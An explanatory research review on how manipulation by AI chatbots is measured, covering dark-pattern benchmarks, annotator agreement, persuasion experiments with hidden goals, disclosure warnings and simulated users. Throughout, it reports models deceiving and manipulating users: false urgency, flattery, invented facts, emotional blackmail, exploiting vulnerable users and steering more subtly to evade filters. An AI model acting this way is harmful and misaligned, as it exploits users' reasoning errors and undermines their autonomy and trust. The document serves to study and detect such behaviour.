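| Matching words in reply B | "ends tonight, so decide now" | none |

Reply B contains the same five words about the deadline, but it is a legitimate warning if the 30-day rule exists. Reply A would also be legitimate if the price rose to £150 in the morning. An annotator can't tell from the replies whether these claims are true and would have to check the shop's terms and past prices. Cherry-picking is even harder to label because the problem is a missing fact, so there is no span to mark.

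### What the rates count

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested language models for dark patterns, a term from research on websites and apps for design tricks that steer people against their intentions. They gave 660 prompts to 14 models, the newest from 2024, and had three of those models judge the 9,240 replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern the prompt was written to provoke. The rate was 79% for sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it), 77% for user retention (fostering a sense of friendship) and 13% for sycophancy.

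The prompts were adversarial, so the 48% doesn't describe ordinary use. The categories are also only loosely related to errors in reasoning. One of the six, harmful generation, covers harmful content the user asked for, which a model can supply without exploiting any bias.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) explicitly asked four models for manipulative rhetoric to deflect attention from 80 claims. Most prompts requested one of three fallacies: whataboutism, which points to some other wrongdoing; ad hominem, which attacks the speaker; or a red herring, which changes the subject. Across 23,990 replies, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47% of the time and GPT-5.5 53%, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused.

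These refusal rates depended heavily on how the request was framed. When the prompt asked for a debate coach's examples for students, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time, but between 89% and 99% of each model's replies named the fallacy they contained. A reader who sees the label "whataboutism" beside an argument is unlikely to fall for it, so these replies hardly exploit anyone even though they contain the technique.

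Yue and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to ordinary conversation. It tests for 15 strategies in 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations with each of 13 models, and also scored all 13,000 dialogues from 0 to 10 on every strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 were the four models that averaged above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although it ranks above three of them on general ability. False urgency was rare, with an average score below 1, while excessive empathy and flattery averaged above 3.

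However, the set-up encouraged manipulation. The prompt gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and asked it to write down how it would reach the goal. The judge saw this plan as well as the reply, and was told to count even weak signs of manipulation and not to give a zero lightly. The scores therefore reflect how models behave when given a hidden goal, as rated by a judge instructed to score readily.

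One of the strategies, "strategic sandbagging", is posing as neutral while steering the user. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for this strategy went up. They suggest the model may only have been wording its replies more cautiously, in which case the judge mistook real neutrality for feigned neutrality.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, in an experiment that caused a scandal, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For each post, their system wrote 16 replies and a language model picked the one to publish. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label the 1,532 published comments for eight biases. The most common label was the availability heuristic, which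 the model assigned to 43.8% of comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared the comments' use of authority and disagreement with earlier findings on human-written arguments from the same forum, but made no such comparison for biases. The 43.8% therefore doesn't show that the AI accounts relied on biases more than people do. They also coded a bias only when the comment itself exhibited it, for example by generalising from one anecdote. This identifies bad reasoning in the text, but an assistant can exploit bad reasoning in the reader without making any error itself, as in reply A.

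### How well annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement between two annotators as Cohen's κ (kappa), which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rare labels can make κ low even when annotators nearly always agree. In Fettach and De Bie's data, one annotator found an appeal to popularity in three of the 50 articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90%, but two people marking articles at random at those rates would agree on 87%. So κ is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23.

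The table gives Jaidka and Ahmed's results by category. The last column compares the Llama model with each of two human raters.

| Bias | What the label means | Share of comments | κ between people | κ, model and each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Treating a vivid case as proof that something is common | 43.8% | 0.76 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Representativeness | Judging likelihood by resemblance to a typical case | 40.5% | 0.96 | 1.00, 0.96 |
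| Attribute substitution | Answering an easier question than the one at issue | 40.4% | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Illusion of validity | Unwarranted certainty based on a neat story | 27.2% | 0.84 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Confirmation bias | Suppressing or dismissing counterevidence | 24.4% | 0.84 | 0.88, 0.96 |
| Law of small numbers | Generalising from a few cases | 20.4% | 0.76 | 0.80, 0.96 |
| Affect | Letting emotion replace analysis | 19.8% | 0.76 | 0.72, 0.96 |
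| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring known frequencies | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.96, 0.80 |

These figures are probably too high. The raters checked labels the model had already assigned, which makes it easy to agree with them. Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same 400 test cases to revise their definitions, and they call the resulting accuracy an upper bound. The perfect score for attribute substitution is particularly doubtful, since an annotator has to identify both the question a comment avoids and the one it answers instead.

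People agree less when they label from scratch. Fettach and De Bie's two annotators averaged a κ of 0.53 on whether an article contained a given trigger. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three raters looked for dark patterns in 24 pieces of AI output and reached 0.63 for tone policing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.11 for sycophancy. The last figure is low partly because the raters saw sycophancy almost everywhere, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two coders in *AI Watchdog* (2026) matched the intended labels with a κ of 0.88, but their material was a script written to contain particular dark patterns, which are easier to find when someone has planted them.

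Model judges tend to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, agreement (κ) was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports 0.66 between two people labelling persuasion strategies, 0.57 between one of them and a model, and 0.74 between the other and the model. For labels of how chatbots respond to disagreement, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports 0.54 between people and 0.52 with the judge, and concludes that much of the difficulty comes from the distinctions themselves.

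Similar agreement scores can hide errors that all go in one direction. The judge in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, had κ values of 0.70 and 0.59 with two people, whose agreement with each other was 0.66. But it identified only 31% of the replies that one person had labelled as agreeing with the user's beliefs, and 46% of those the other had labelled that way. An estimate of sycophancy based on that judge would be too low. Kran and colleagues also found signs of favouritism, with Gemini detecting less brand bias in replies from Gemini models than the other two judges did.

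The judge in Yue and colleagues' benchmark has weaker support. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues, and their totals correlated with the judge's at 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about 21% of the variation in the human ones, though Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency. They also had to rescale everyone's scores before comparing them, because some people's totals ran from 0 to 120 while the judge's were mostly between 20 and 40. The comparison therefore gives no reason to treat a particular total, such as 30, as high.

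Kanke used two models as judges and no human judges. Their agreement (κ) was 0.87 for ad hominem and 0.84 for whataboutism, but 0.68 for red herrings, where they had to decide whether a remark was relevant. Two judges can make the same mistake, and Kanke treats the finer distinctions as provisional until people have checked them.

### Responding to the cue instead of the technique

A judge can correctly detect a technique in a text but misidentify where it occurs. Fettach and De Bie tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed items and false alarms. The models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers in an article when given ten annotated examples, close to the 0.75 between the two annotators. The best model scored 0.22 at locating the triggers, compared with 0.50 between the annotators.

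The models over-predicted negativity bias, authority bias and declinism (idealising the past), three triggers with obvious cues. Only 9% of the passages they marked for these three matched the reference annotations, and 61% were in text that no annotator had marked for any bias. Among the unmarked passages that the models attributed to authority bias, 59% contained a word such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a sentence that merely cited a public health agency as the source of a fact.

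The models had one-line definitions, while the annotators had the full codebook, so better instructions might narrow the gap. The texts were also news articles, not chatbot replies. Still, a judge with this habit would probably flag "ends tonight, so decide now" in both warranty replies. Using that judge as a filter in training could teach a chatbot to avoid the usual words but keep the technique, much as filtering led Williams and colleagues' booking assistant to steer more subtly.

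### Patterns across turns

Some techniques can't be detected from a single reply. Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it (the illusory truth effect), and Fettach and De Bie's annotators often had to link several passages to mark one instance. A chatbot could make the same claim once in each of ten replies, and a judge reading them separately would find no repetition. El-Sayed and colleagues warn more generally that long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice.

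Several of Yue and colleagues' rules refer to earlier turns. Avoiding a clear conclusion for two or more turns in a row can count as "obfuscation", and "doubling down" requires the user to have already pointed out an error. The judge found no doubling down in the 13,000 dialogues. Yue and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but the result also depends on how often the simulated user challenged the model.

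They also report that models tended to blur the issue and endorse the user's mistakes early on, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and encourage dependence or use emotional blackmail towards the end. However, each dialogue had only four turns, and the judge was told that a strategy might begin in the first round and take effect in the third.

*CoMPASS* (2026) had two model judges rate 800 conversations of up to 12 turns for behaviour that encourages one-sided attachment to a chatbot. The judges agreed more about whole conversations than about single turns, partly because averaging over turns cancels random errors. Their rankings of whole conversations correlated at between 0.62 and 0.75, depending on the behaviour. These correlations compare only the order of the conversations, so the judges could still disagree about how bad they all are.

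The choice of judge may matter more than how much of the conversation the judge is shown. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, switching annotator models changed three to five times as many labels as extending the context from 4 turns to 16. But those labels described individual replies, so the result doesn't show that 4 turns are enough to detect a strategy that unfolds over 10 turns.

### The same words and different readers

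Even a perfectly reliable label would not show how the same reply affects different readers. Suppose the assistant writes, "About one in ten of these laptops breaks down in its third year. One owner lost her whole thesis that way." One user had thought the risk was 1% and now thinks it is 10%, so the reply has informed them. Another already knew it was 10%, but the thesis story stays in their mind and they make the predictable error of raising their estimate to nearer 25%. Fettach and De Bie's codebook would not label the reply, because it exempts personal stories that come with statistics.

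Labels can also flag a reply that exploits nobody. For example, a shopper who knows the shop's deadlines are always fake will ignore the false urgency in reply A. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, subject knowledge and message timing among the factors that affect how easily someone is persuaded. None of these appears in the reply.

Sycophancy is the hardest technique to detect from a reply alone, because "Yes, you're right" can be accurate feedback to one user and reinforce another's mistake. Fettach and De Bie left confirmation bias out of their codebook because it depends on what a particular reader already believes, so it can't be identified from the text alone. Jaidka and Ahmed kept the term but applied it to comments that dismiss counterevidence, which an annotator can recognize without knowing anything about the reader.

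Under a definition based on bounded rationality, whether a reply is manipulative depends on whether the system gained from a predictable error in that particular user's reasoning. From a label, a researcher can conclude at most that the reply is of a kind that often works by exploiting such an error. Researchers would have to test separately whether labelled techniques are associated with larger changes in belief. Labels are more informative when a researcher also knows who received each reply, because the researcher can then check whether an assistant targets vulnerable users. Fettach and De Bie propose giving the detector an explicit model of the reader and testing its labels against readers' responses, but this would bring back the human model that labelling was meant to avoid.

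## Do manipulative techniques predict how far beliefs move?

If replies containing manipulative techniques moved beliefs further than other replies, a developer could roughly estimate a model's effect on users by screening it for those techniques. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured propensity separately from efficacy, which is how far a model's conversations change what people believe or do. The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

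### A hidden goal with and without techniques

In each domain, about a third of the participants read static cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. Under *non-explicit steering*, the researchers instructed the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Under *explicit steering*, they instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. They tracked eight of these, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency.

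The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The table shows the percentage of people who changed their beliefs, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
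| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

(An appendix to the study counts a belief as strengthened only if it covers at least half the distance to the end of the scale, so someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80. By that rule, the one-point moves in the earlier example of systems X and Y would not count.)

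In the policy conversations, more than three times as many replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering, yet the share of people who flipped rose by only about three points. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval for it runs from −3 to +9 points, so the techniques may still have had a modest effect. The researchers compared the two kinds of steering on four outcomes in each of the three domains. Three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all favouring explicit steering: strengthening in finance, and both belief measures in health. The researchers conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, which fits these mixed results.

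Manipulative techniques made no significant difference to what people did, but talking to the model sometimes did. About 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after a policy conversation, compared with 34% after reading the cards. About 61% staked their bonus on their investment strategy after a conversation, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Donations to the campaign group and purchases of the supplement did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

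In the health conversations, explicit steering raised the share of flips from 41% to 55%, which suggests that techniques may matter. But the prompt may have changed more than the number of techniques. When the health model was given only a goal, participants found it repetitive and poorly informed. They rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the policy model, and explicit steering raised the rating to 3.3. The researchers suspect that safety guardrails kept the model too close to the information in its instructions. Explicit steering might have worked by making the conversation less rigid rather than by adding fear or guilt, but without a count of techniques in the health conversations, we can't tell which explanation is right.

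The unusually persuasive health cards also distort comparisons between domains. Under explicit steering, a larger share of people strengthened their beliefs in the health domain (59%) than in finance (49%), but the odds ratio is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 233 people, who considered either purchases or emotional dilemmas. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, someone helping a hypothetical user choose a fitness tracker might see a suitable one, one that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One agent was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting one of the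 harmful options, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological strategies, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures. The gap is large either way.)

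Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. Their result supports a narrower claim, that giving the agent a list of strategies added little. The prompt for the agent without the list still offered it 100 points for steering the user to the target option and told it to consider the vulnerabilities associated with the user's personality before selecting a strategy. A capable model with those instructions may well flatter and mislead people unprompted, and the paper reports the mix of strategies only for the agent that had the list. Each group also had only about 39 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

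The strategies did make the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with the list of strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a goal and none for the neutral agent. If some users notice a heavy-handed tactic and resist it, adding a technique can reduce the system's influence as much as it increases it.

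### Labels and individual conversations

Comparing prompts measures the effect of a whole style of conversation. To study individual techniques, the DeepMind researchers also checked whether people changed their minds more often in policy conversations that contained a given technique. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Blaming an out-group and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more change in belief.

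These correlations are hard to interpret. The model decided when to use each technique, so it may have used fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look counterproductive even if it helped. The researchers also tested many pairs of techniques and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Finally, the model that labeled the techniques was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of borderline ones, and random labeling errors weaken any real correlation.

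Shen and colleagues tested existing detectors more directly on PUPPET, their dataset of 1,035 advice conversations. They randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions. The assistant had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one, or none, and either knew the user's profile or did not. An assistant with a harmful incentive might encourage a lonely user to depend on it. Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score every conversation with prompts from earlier detection work, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief rating moved in either direction.

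| What the detector scores | Correlation with the size of the shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, by a method built for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
| Truthfulness or deception | 0.007 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| Mental manipulation present or absent | −0.022 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy present or absent | −0.023 |

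The only significant predictor of how far beliefs moved is a general rating of persuasiveness, which doesn't detect techniques and explains about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues describe technique detectors as classifiers of language, not predictors of behaviour.

A correlation near zero is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because individual belief shifts are so noisy. In these data, they had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose a technique appears in half of all conversations and really does add three points to the average shift. The correlation between the technique and the shift would be:

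0.5 × 3 / 22 ≈ 0.07

A three-point effect would matter to a company with a hundred million users, but a correlation of 0.07 is barely detectable with 1,035 people. The results make a large average effect unlikely, at least for techniques that GPT-4o can recognise, but they can't distinguish a technique that doesn't work from a label that is usually wrong. Counting movement in either direction also groups people the assistant repelled with those it persuaded.

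### Predicting the shift from the transcript

Shen and colleagues then asked language models to predict the shift directly rather than from the techniques. Each model read the conversation, the belief statement and the person's starting rating, then estimated the person's rating afterwards. The predicted shift was this estimate minus the starting rating. Across the four models tested, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best.

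That is far higher than any detector's result, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The detectors didn't have the starting rating, which by itself helps predict the shift, both because of regression to the mean and because a rating near one end of the scale has little room to move further in that direction. Some of the models' success could therefore come from the starting rating rather than the conversation.

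For individual users, the models' predictions were also only slightly more accurate than predicting the average shift for everyone. GPT-4o's predictions missed by 14 points on average. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 20 points, and the other models' were between 21 and 22. Predicting the average shift for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of about 22, the standard deviation of the shifts. GPT-4o therefore reduced the error by around a tenth, and Llama-3.1-70B hardly reduced it at all.

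Adding the user's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 0.38 to 0.42, while GPT-4o got very slightly worse. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how far people's beliefs would move, while Llama and Gemini overestimated it.

GPT-4o's highest correlation, 0.54, was for assistants with a harmful incentive and the user's profile. All four models had their lowest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.34, for assistants with a prosocial incentive and the user's profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that an overt strategy is easier for a model to read. This is a guess, since three of the four models showed no significant difference in error size across the six conditions.

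A definition of manipulation needs a human model that can estimate what a user would have believed after a different reply. These models' predictions were far off even though they were given the actual reply. The predictions may be accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of conversations, but they couldn't support a judgment that a particular reply manipulated a particular person.

### Disclosing the techniques to users

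Pointing out manipulative techniques during a conversation can also test how far influence depends on them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, a notice appeared after the agent's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and revealed the agent's hidden incentive. The other 250 people talked to the same agent without these warnings or explanations.

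On the usual scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's objective without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for differences between topics, the estimated reduction was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.3. People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

The experiment supports the view that much of this influence depends on users not noticing it. It is less clear that exposing the techniques helped, because the interface disclosed the tactic, the incentive and the fact of manipulation together, and the researchers did not test them separately. On a seven-point scale, users who saw the disclosures rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 3.5, compared with 5.0 for those who did not. People discount advice from a source they distrust, however it is phrased, so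 a single sentence about the hidden goal might have worked as well. The researchers did not test the warnings with an honest assistant, so it is unclear whether users learned to spot manipulation or simply to distrust the chatbot. Some users may also have been reluctant to admit that the agent influenced them after being warned that it was trying to.

Regression to the mean probably raised the figures for both groups, because participants chose from topics they had rated low on belief and confidence. This doesn't change the 12-point gap between the groups, but the 78% reduction could be an underestimate. If three points of the rise in each group were drift, the disclosures would have removed nearly all of the agent's influence, reducing it from 12.3 points to 0.3.

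The method can't yet protect users of commercial chatbots because its tags came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. The researchers had tried to label replies from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs (κ of 0.11 at best). This difficulty in recognising tactics may explain why text-based detectors fail to predict changes in belief.

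### Facts, personalisation and volume

The experiments so far looked for influence where psychologists would expect manipulation. Much larger studies of political persuasion suggest that models persuade most effectively by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In each conversation, the prompt gave the model one of eight strategies, chosen at random.

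Models that focused on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points compared with a control group, while models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points. Two psychological strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than this basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and shared personal experience.

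Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and political party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. Other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring messages to personality, so the effect may depend on how a system personalises its messages and what it promotes. But the result counts against the idea that a persuasive model must work out each listener's particular weakness, as the adversary in the two-squares game did.

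Hackenburg and colleagues then counted checkable factual claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more. The average correlation was 0.76, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

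This 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 0.137 for the best detector, so the two figures don't show that facts matter five times as much as techniques. The larger figure compares averages for whole strategies, in which individual differences cancel out, while the smaller one compares single conversations. If the number of claims varied between conversations with a standard deviation of ten, then at 0.30 points per claim, a difference of one standard deviation would correspond to three points of belief change. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 22, as in PUPPET, the correlation would be about 0.14. The random assignment of strategies is better evidence that information matters, because it showed that asking models for facts made them more persuasive.

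The effect also partly outlasted the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had produced was still there.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much volume matters by removing it. Their human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success, yet the AI moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

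The researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. Against debaters who had since received extra coaching, its advantage fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The coaching had led the debaters to make 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, but their persuasiveness increased by only one point, which wasn't significant. This is roughly consistent with the earlier study's estimate of 0.30 points per claim, which implies a gain of about half a point from 1.6 more claims.

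The limit on length and speed affected more than the number of facts the AI could give. A 51-word reply also has less room for reassurance, examples or answers to what the other person said, and a delay of a minute and a half may make any conversation less absorbing. The result shows that the AI's advantage depended on producing a lot of text quickly. This is consistent with the advantage coming from the information in that text, but doesn't establish that it did.

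### Is the exploited limit the capacity to check claims?

If facts persuade better than fear and flattery, much of AI persuasion may be rational, since someone who learns 25 relevant facts ought to change their mind more than someone who learns five. But in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These studies suggest, but do not establish, that people are vulnerable because they can't check many claims in a short time, a weakness missing from most lists of manipulative techniques.

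Users may have too little time to check the AI's claims. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves about 22 seconds for each of 25 claims, including the time to read it and type a reply. Users also rarely try to check. In the disclosure experiment, people who had been warned about manipulation asked for sources or proof in 21 of their 1,927 messages. Knowing more about an issue seems to help a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

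Users who can't check claims lack time or information, and they make an error only if they draw the wrong conclusion from being unable to check. Suppose a user starts out 50% confident that a policy works and treats every supporting claim as slightly favourable evidence, 1.1 times as likely to appear if the policy works as if it doesn't.

after 5 claims: odds = 1.1^5 ≈ 1.6, so belief ≈ 62%

after 25 claims: odds = 1.1^25 ≈ 10.8, so belief ≈ 92%

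If the claims are accurate, independent and representative of the evidence, 92% is the right answer. If the model could have produced 25 equally impressive claims for the other side, the number of claims is almost no evidence about the policy, and the user should have stayed near 50%. The user sees the same conversation in both cases. A system that benefits when the user moves to 92% in the second case would be exploiting a predictable error, the habit of treating selected claims as a fair sample. It would meet the bounded-rationality definition without using any of the eight techniques in the DeepMind study.

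A long, detailed reply may persuade people by making the model look expert, whether or not they weigh its individual claims. People may also change their beliefs because the facts are new to them and mostly true, which is ordinary learning. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that makes more claims could both teach people more and mislead them more.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the number of claims, their accuracy and the help people get with checking them. If the replies exploit people's limited capacity to check claims, false claims should persuade about as well as true ones when people have no help. Giving people time and a reliable fact-checker should then make the false claims less persuasive, with little effect on the true ones. If long replies work by looking expert, cutting the claims but keeping the length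 should change their persuasiveness little.

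## Can a simulated user serve as the human model?

Instead of building a human model, we could have a language model play the human. Researchers already use simulated users in experiments. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable, and Abdulhai and colleagues estimated how far a simulated listener's beliefs moved from the truth. A definition could likewise call a policy manipulative relative to a particular simulated user.

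### How the procedure would work

1. **Persona.** The researcher prompts a model to play someone with a given background, goal and set of weaknesses, such as an anxious student buying a laptop.
2. **Starting belief.** The prompt states how strongly the student believes that the extended warranty is good value, or the researcher asks for a rating from 0 to 100.
3. **Dialogue.** The simulated student talks to the shopping assistant for, say, ten turns.
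4. **Belief query.** The researcher copies the transcript and asks for a new rating in the copy, so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.
5. **Baseline.** The same persona, with the same starting belief, talks to a baseline policy, such as an assistant that gives only the plain facts.

For a policy π and a simulated user M:

influence of π on M = average over personas of (final belief under π − final belief under the baseline)

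A bounded-rationality definition also requires that the system gain from the difference and that an error caused it. The researcher can see the gain in sales figures. To look for the error, the researcher could rerun the conversation and tell the student to ignore the "normal price" of £150. If the influence disappears, anchoring probably caused it.

This procedure lets researchers calculate things that no experiment on people can measure. A researcher can copy a simulated shopper at turn three and continue the conversation with two different replies, whereas a real shopper can receive only one of them. Researchers can also study rare groups easily by giving every simulated user the vulnerable persona.

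All these results describe the simulated user. They apply to people only if the simulated user behaves as people do, makes the same errors, and changes its beliefs for similar reasons.

### Behaviour in customer service

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of behaviour. The test used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o differed from people in several ways.

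| Share of customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each measure of this kind, with value M for the simulator and H for people, they calculated:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scored 67 for uncertainty but only 7 for short turns. An overall index combines four groups of such measures with two others: how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

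The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated customers volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. In a test for manipulation, the same habits could exaggerate a system's influence. A user who reveals more gives the system more to exploit, and one who rarely objects leaves false claims unchallenged. However, a shopping assistant can also benefit when customers are too impatient to read carefully, and a test without impatient simulated customers would not measure that effect.

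The index compares averages over many conversations, so it can't show whether a simulator includes the right mix of people. If every simulated customer were moderately polite, the average could be right even though nobody was rude or deferential. This matters for manipulation because a policy may affect only a minority of users.

As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would reward it for pleasing an unusually appreciative user.

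Outside the GPT series, models with higher general ability weren't consistently better at simulating users. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini's simulation more human with a persona prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, the prompt made some features more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They call this a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out better prompts.

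### Which people does the simulator represent?

A single simulated user may represent some groups better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o played the agent throughout. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, and then calculated:

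calibration error = average gap between success with people and success with the simulator, weighted by the number of human conversations at each level

The error was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% versus 50.6%). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya.

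Part of the overall error may come from the way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used only five simulated runs per task, and an agent that completes a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Such a task would go into the 0% level, and people would then seem to do surprisingly well on it. This doesn't easily explain the gap between dialects, because the simulated results were the same for both groups.

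The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, if manipulation is defined relative to a simulated user, the same shopping assistant could count as manipulative with one simulator but not with another. Seshadri and colleagues also examined a sample of failed conversations. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated customers and 24.5% with people, who more often misunderstood or only partly followed their instructions.

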